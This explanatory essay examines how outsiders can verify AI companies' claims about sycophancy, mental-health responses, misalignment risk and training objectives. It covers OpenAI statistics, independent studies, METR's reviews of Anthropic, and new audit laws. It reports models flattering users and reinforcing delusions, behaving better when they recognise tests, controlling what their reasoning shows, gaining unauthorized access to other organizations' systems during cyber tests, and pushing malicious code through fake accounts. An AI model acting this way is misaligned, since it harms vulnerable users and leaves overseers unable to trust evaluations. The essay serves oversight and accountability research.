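OpenAI says it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to flatter users less. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, the company scored replies for flattery and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the average score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

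The A/B tests are better evidence because they used a random sample of replies to real users. The fixed-message test may exaggerate the gain if its scoring resembled the scoring used in training, since the model would have been trained to do well on it. OpenAI didn't say what share of replies to real users counted as flattery, so a 75% drop could be from 20% to 5% or from 2% to 0.5%.

After some users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes a notice in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start", but no flattery. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It announced the update, as it had promised to do for subtle changes, but the update may have partly offset the earlier change. That depends on whether "Great start" counts as flattery, which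 OpenAI decided for itself in its tests.

### Replies to people in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards. The same sentence mentioned that more than 170 mental health experts had helped. The experts' own figures for the reduction were lower, though a reader could easily conclude from that sentence that they had measured the 65–80%.

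| Subject | Fall in substandard replies, real conversations | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' grading | Replies meeting the standard, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5, from 15 August. Because the columns have different baselines and different graders, the numbers in one can't be used to confirm those in another.

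OpenAI called the clinicians independent, but they came from a network it had set up. Members of the network also wrote ideal replies for mental health prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the same people did both the writing and the grading. The graders agreed 71–77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time, so the grading was informative but far from exact.

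Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI created the tests on mental health and emotional reliance after releasing the August version, then ran that version on them. It built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled poorly, which can exaggerate progress. Suppose two equally good versions each fail a random tenth of hard conversations. On a test made only of the old version's failures, the old version would score zero and the new one about 90%.

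The estimates for real conversations are less vulnerable to this problem, but they depend on software that finds rare cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in how it measures rare events could change its numbers significantly. It didn't report how often ChatGPT's replies to these people had fallen short before or after the update.

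OpenAI published a few sample replies but not the tests it developed with clinicians, which it kept for internal use. Privacy is a good reason to withhold real conversations, but not overall failure rates. The announcement also contains no outcome data, such as whether more users sought help. Staff who read troubling chats may know more about individual cases, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team is tiny and can't keep up.

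### New models and new tests

In December 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on the company's tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

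By then OpenAI had changed the tests. A simulated user now responds to whatever the model writes, and graders check every reply instead of only the last one. This is an improvement, because some problems appear only in long conversations. But OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, so nobody can compare Astra's scores with GPT-5's rise from 27% to 92%.

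Comparing each model only with a recent predecessor can also hide a slow decline. If five releases in a row each lost two points, every drop might look like random variation, but the total loss would be ten points. OpenAI could avoid this by running one old model, such as the August 2025 version of GPT-5, on every new test.

OpenAI runs its standard safety tests without the safeguards around the model, so the scores don't describe the whole app. Those safeguards can matter, and they now include "safety summaries", which ChatGPT uses to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. OpenAI has tested this feature internally.

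### What independent testers found

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. They tested each model on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which developers' programs use to send messages to a model. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and access method. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. On the website, research assistants copied each message across by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, including flattery, reinforcing delusions and referring the user to outside help.

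On the website, GPT-4o's flattery score averaged 1.66 per reply and GPT-5's averaged 0.78, which is 53% lower. GPT-4o's total score for harmful behaviour was three times GPT-5's. Both results support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was better. But GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply, more often than it pushed back. The definition of flattery included overt praise, so some of this may be praise like "Great start", which OpenAI doesn't count.

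On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o suggested it most at the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on, which is better for someone whose delusions are getting worse. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because there were 14 conversations per combination and the graders agreed only moderately.

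Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3 and three rival chatbots on a much larger scale, with 57,000 replies. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, including 1,000 in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. A language model graded whether each reply validated the writer, softened criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. The researchers also presented another 1,000 disputes from both sides and counted how often a chatbot told both parties they were in the right.

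| Chatbot | Flattery on the consumer website | Flattery through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

The tests behind ChatGPT's 81.6% and OpenAI's score of 0.052 for GPT-5 measure different things. Klem and Peters chose situations that called for criticism, and they counted gentle or sympathetic wording that may sometimes be appropriate. Telling both sides of a dispute that they are right is harder to defend, and ChatGPT did this 24.2 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. The study included no older version of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flattery has fallen since 2025, but it is evidence that OpenAI hasn't solved the problem.

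The choice of test can reverse a model's ranking. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which Gemini was the most flattering model on one benchmark and the least flattering on another.

### A product that keeps changing

API tests are cheap and easy to automate. Klem and Peters cite a review that found 96% of 113 flattery studies relied mainly on them. But most people use the app or website, where the system prompt and other additions can change the replies. The size and direction of the difference vary by model, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

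The model behind an API name can also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, a public benchmark, for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the API name had not changed.

Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a warning that test results can quickly become outdated. It may also be the best outside support for OpenAI's claim about distressed users. The improved version OpenAI launched on 3 October is a likely explanation, though the API tests may have started before then. The comparison was possible only because someone had recorded a baseline in August.

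OpenAI can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from users by explaining a trial in which the system could send individual messages on sensitive subjects to a different model (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a tester who keeps asking makes the conversation less realistic.

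Test conversations differ from real ones in other ways. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' tests, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, but kept typing, and GPT-5 played along. The researchers also used temporary chats to keep one test from affecting the next. This excluded memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has seen memory worsen flattery in some cases. People in crisis may also talk to ChatGPT for hours, far longer than 20 turns.

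### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave better because a conversation looks like a test. Unlike Volkswagen's engine software, it can learn this behavior in training without anyone intending it. Researchers look for signs of it in the reasoning that some models write before answering.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about how the model would otherwise behave.

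A model can score better on safety tests just because it recognises more of them as tests. Suppose two models each give a harmful reply in 2% of the conversations they don't recognise as tests, and in none of those they do. If the older model recognises 27.7% of tests, its measured failure rate is 1.45%. If the newer one recognises 41.1%, its rate is 1.18%, nearly a fifth lower, even though both give real users harmful replies equally often.

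Test recognition probably doesn't explain all of Astra's gains. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' past work, and Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

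These rates come from tests of deception, sabotage and coding. A staged mental health crisis may be easier or harder to recognise as a test. Sampling replies to real users, as OpenAI did in its A/B tests of GPT-5, avoids the problem because there is no test to recognise. Outsiders can do this only if OpenAI lets them or users donate their conversations.

### What the lawsuits have revealed

Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was too flattering and psychologically manipulative. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

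OpenAI admits it launched the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts, which gives the allegation some support. But that update came almost a year after GPT-4o's original release, so the admission doesn't show that staff gave similar warnings before that release.

State officials have since asked for records that could show more about whether OpenAI's claims are true. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general issued a subpoena for documents on flattery and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

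So far these are allegations, and the most detailed public evidence about ChatGPT's reward signals still comes from OpenAI's posts. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI says it looks at usage patterns in A/B tests before a launch. Considering usage when deciding whether to release a model is different from rewarding the model for it during training, but either could favour a flattering version. To determine what happened in April 2025, a court would need the list of reward signals with their weights, the A/B results on usage, and the messages in which staff discussed whether to launch.

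## Independent reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the new audit laws

A lawsuit can force an AI company to open its records, but often only years after the events. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has voluntarily shown some of its records to outside reviewers. Its main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR has mostly checked claims that Anthropic's models pose little danger, which are broader than a claim to have changed an objective. But Anthropic bases those claims partly on how it trained the models, so a reviewer has to judge whether the training had the intended effect.

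### The argument for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

Anthropic supports this claim with evidence from its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the specific training these models received, and its tests of the models. Each line of evidence is weaker than the conclusion. For example, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training produced hidden misalignment.

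Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each of the four lines of evidence divides them by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, or a chance of about 1%. If all four lines share a flaw and amount to only one, the odds are 1 to 3, or a chance of 25%. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

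### METR's review of October 2026

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If they are right, the risk may not stay low once Anthropic builds a more capable model, and the low risk in July is weak evidence that training gave the current models the right aims.

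The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably have produced the same finding when the risk was higher.

METR read an internal version of the report that included examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, but the omission made its monitoring look better than it was, and readers of the public version had no way to correct for that.

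Jurkovic and colleagues state at the start that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal report. They could therefore judge whether the argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had described its training and tests accurately.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, readers can't judge the effect of a veto from published reviews alone, because a vetoed review would not be published.

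A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had drawn on more sources: unredacted drafts, an internal Anthropic review and interviews with staff. METR still warned that its practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different claim, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key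 field.

A company could truthfully write that METR agreed in both 2026 reviews that the risk was low, but this summary would leave out that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and doubted its methods in October.

### A faster laboratory and redacted evidence

METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

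Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, but other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The baseline adds to the uncertainty, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Suppose its index normally rises by 1.3 points a month but rose by only 1 during the baseline period. A later rise of 1.9 points a month would look like a 1.9-fold acceleration, although it would be only about 1.5 times the normal rate.

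Outside experts can't examine most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but it found some of the missing evidence hard to describe without revealing it.

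Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, which makes the redactions more of a problem because an outside expert might have interpreted it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

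METR revealed one difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. According to Brinsa, the public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

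The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for research accelerated by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

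### An incident found while preparing for METR

Outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the internet.

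That scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. A request for a dated history of every reward signal might likewise lead a company to discover an unnoticed change in its own training.

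Anthropic has since promised reviewers more regular access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. This removes one weakness of the October review. But if the new terms still allow redactions, Anthropic could let METR publish its verdict and redact the evidence for it, as largely happened in November.

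METR has also reviewed OpenAI. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in how the company monitored its AI agents.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

Training records can show what a company trained a model to do, but the model may not behave that way in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem by testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave.

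They first trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, which improved its test scores but not its results on separate audits. They also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from facing the dilemma itself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

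The first result shows how a company could make an honest claim that misleads. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of both the company's test cases and an auditor's. After training on cases like the company's, it misbehaves in 2% of the company's test cases and 19% of the auditor's. The company could announce a 90% reduction, and its records would confirm both the new training and the improved score. Only the auditor's cases would show that the model had hardly improved on other cases. An auditor therefore needs test cases that the company hasn't seen, and a description of the training material to check that the test cases don't resemble it.

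Training on principles generalized further in these experiments, but the near-zero result comes from a single test. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May study's finding that some kinds of training generalize better than others, but it is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic has solved the problem.

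Even an improvement in an outsider's test can be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in the institute's testing. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been aware that they were being tested.

### Levels of assurance

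Reviewers with very different access can reach the same verdict, so readers need to know how much each reviewer checked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 1, they examine a particular system for a limited time, much as outside testers do now. Level 4 requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, a degree of confidence that an international treaty might need.

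The table applies this scale to an invented claim that a company has stopped using customers' ratings to train its chatbot. It gives examples of the access each level might require for this claim.

| Level | Access | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks with the finished model, plus documents chosen by the company | The model flattered users less in these tests, and the documents fit the claim |
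| 2 | Training settings, internal test results and interviews with staff | The company removed the ratings, if its records are genuine and complete |
| 3 | Repeated access over several training runs, with records chosen by the auditor | The company kept the ratings out of later models too, and would have found it hard to hide them |
| 4 | Continuous access and tamper-resistant logs that link each training run to the model in use | The model in use was trained without the ratings, even if the company tried to deceive the auditor |

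By this measure, METR's October review does not reach even level 1, because METR only read a report for it and did not test any models. The access for the November assessment was closer to level 2. Even level 4 would show only what went into the training, not whether users now get less flattery.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. Her main complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views.

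This objection is strong for a claim like "the risk is low", which has no agreed measure. It applies much less to a claim that a company removed a reward signal on a certain date, because an auditor with the training settings can check whether that is true. A company that wants credit for changing an objective could therefore help by making its claim equally specific.

### What the laws require

New laws in three American states cover the largest AI developers. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them.

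| Law | Main duties | Could an auditor check a training objective? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The law requires no independent audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | The law requires no independent audit |
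| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Yes, if the objective is within the scope of the audit |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Document how the model was trained; for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks | EU officials can request the documentation; outside evaluators mainly test the model |

California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. That could cover, for example, a false claim that a company had trained a model to refuse help with biological weapons. But the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not normally cover a false claim about flattery, though ordinary consumer law might. Whistleblowers may be the best source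 of evidence under SB 53, since an employee who worked on the training would know what the company had changed.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials will receive incident reports sooner than in California, but those reports will cover an undisclosed change to a reward signal only if the change causes an incident.

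Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful these audits are for checking a training objective will depend on the standard the auditors use. Auditors who use the company's own published framework can check the objective only if the framework includes it.

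Companies have some freedom to decide what their frameworks include. The campaigner Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Flexibility is a reasonable aim when methods change every few months, but an auditor can only check a company against commitments it has made. Vague entries in China's algorithm registry cause the same difficulty.

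EU law comes closest to requiring companies to state the objective itself. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document "what the model is designed to optimise for", along with training methods and main design choices. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, so its officials could compare a company's public claim with the company's technical description. They would still need training logs to tell whether the description was true.

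For models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the code of practice also provides for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. They mainly test what a model can do and how it behaves, so they could find that a claimed change in training had not worked but might not learn what the change was. The provider has to give the technical documentation only to the authorities and, in part, to companies that build on the model, so the public won't see it.

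### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies' most serious objection to deeper audits is security. A reviewer's laptop is one more place from which someone could steal a model or the details of how to train it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly addresses this risk because the six reviewers use company hardware, but it doesn't address McCandlish's concern that published details could help competitors.

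A full list of reward signals and their weights could save a rival months of experiments. A statement that user ratings had less weight in June than in April, or that substandard replies fell from 2% to 1%, would reveal much less. An auditor could publish statements like these and show the more sensitive details to a regulator.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest developer covered by New York's law 1% of its annual revenue. Skilled reviewers are probably scarcer than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job. Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they have to rely on samples and AI searches, and Anthropic's first scan shows that such a search can miss an incident. A company may also train and release several models between yearly audits.

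Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would generally have to withdraw. AI companies also give METR access to their models and tokens to run them. METR needs that access for much of its research and could lose it by offending a company.

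METR's published work is the best evidence that its reviewers weren't trying to please Anthropic. They called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and its report "far from adequate" in October. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. This safeguard was weakest in the November assessment, where Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence.

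Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, while Anthropic invited METR and, as Gyges argues, can revoke its access. Laws like the one in Illinois would require audits, but a company that selects and pays its auditor, as Meta did in its housing settlement, can still choose a lenient one.

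A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this problem is serious but fixable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

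A state could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. Repeating their measurements would be harder. A second auditor can measure the same chimney again, but can check a training run only if the company has kept the settings, the data and a copy of the model from before the change.
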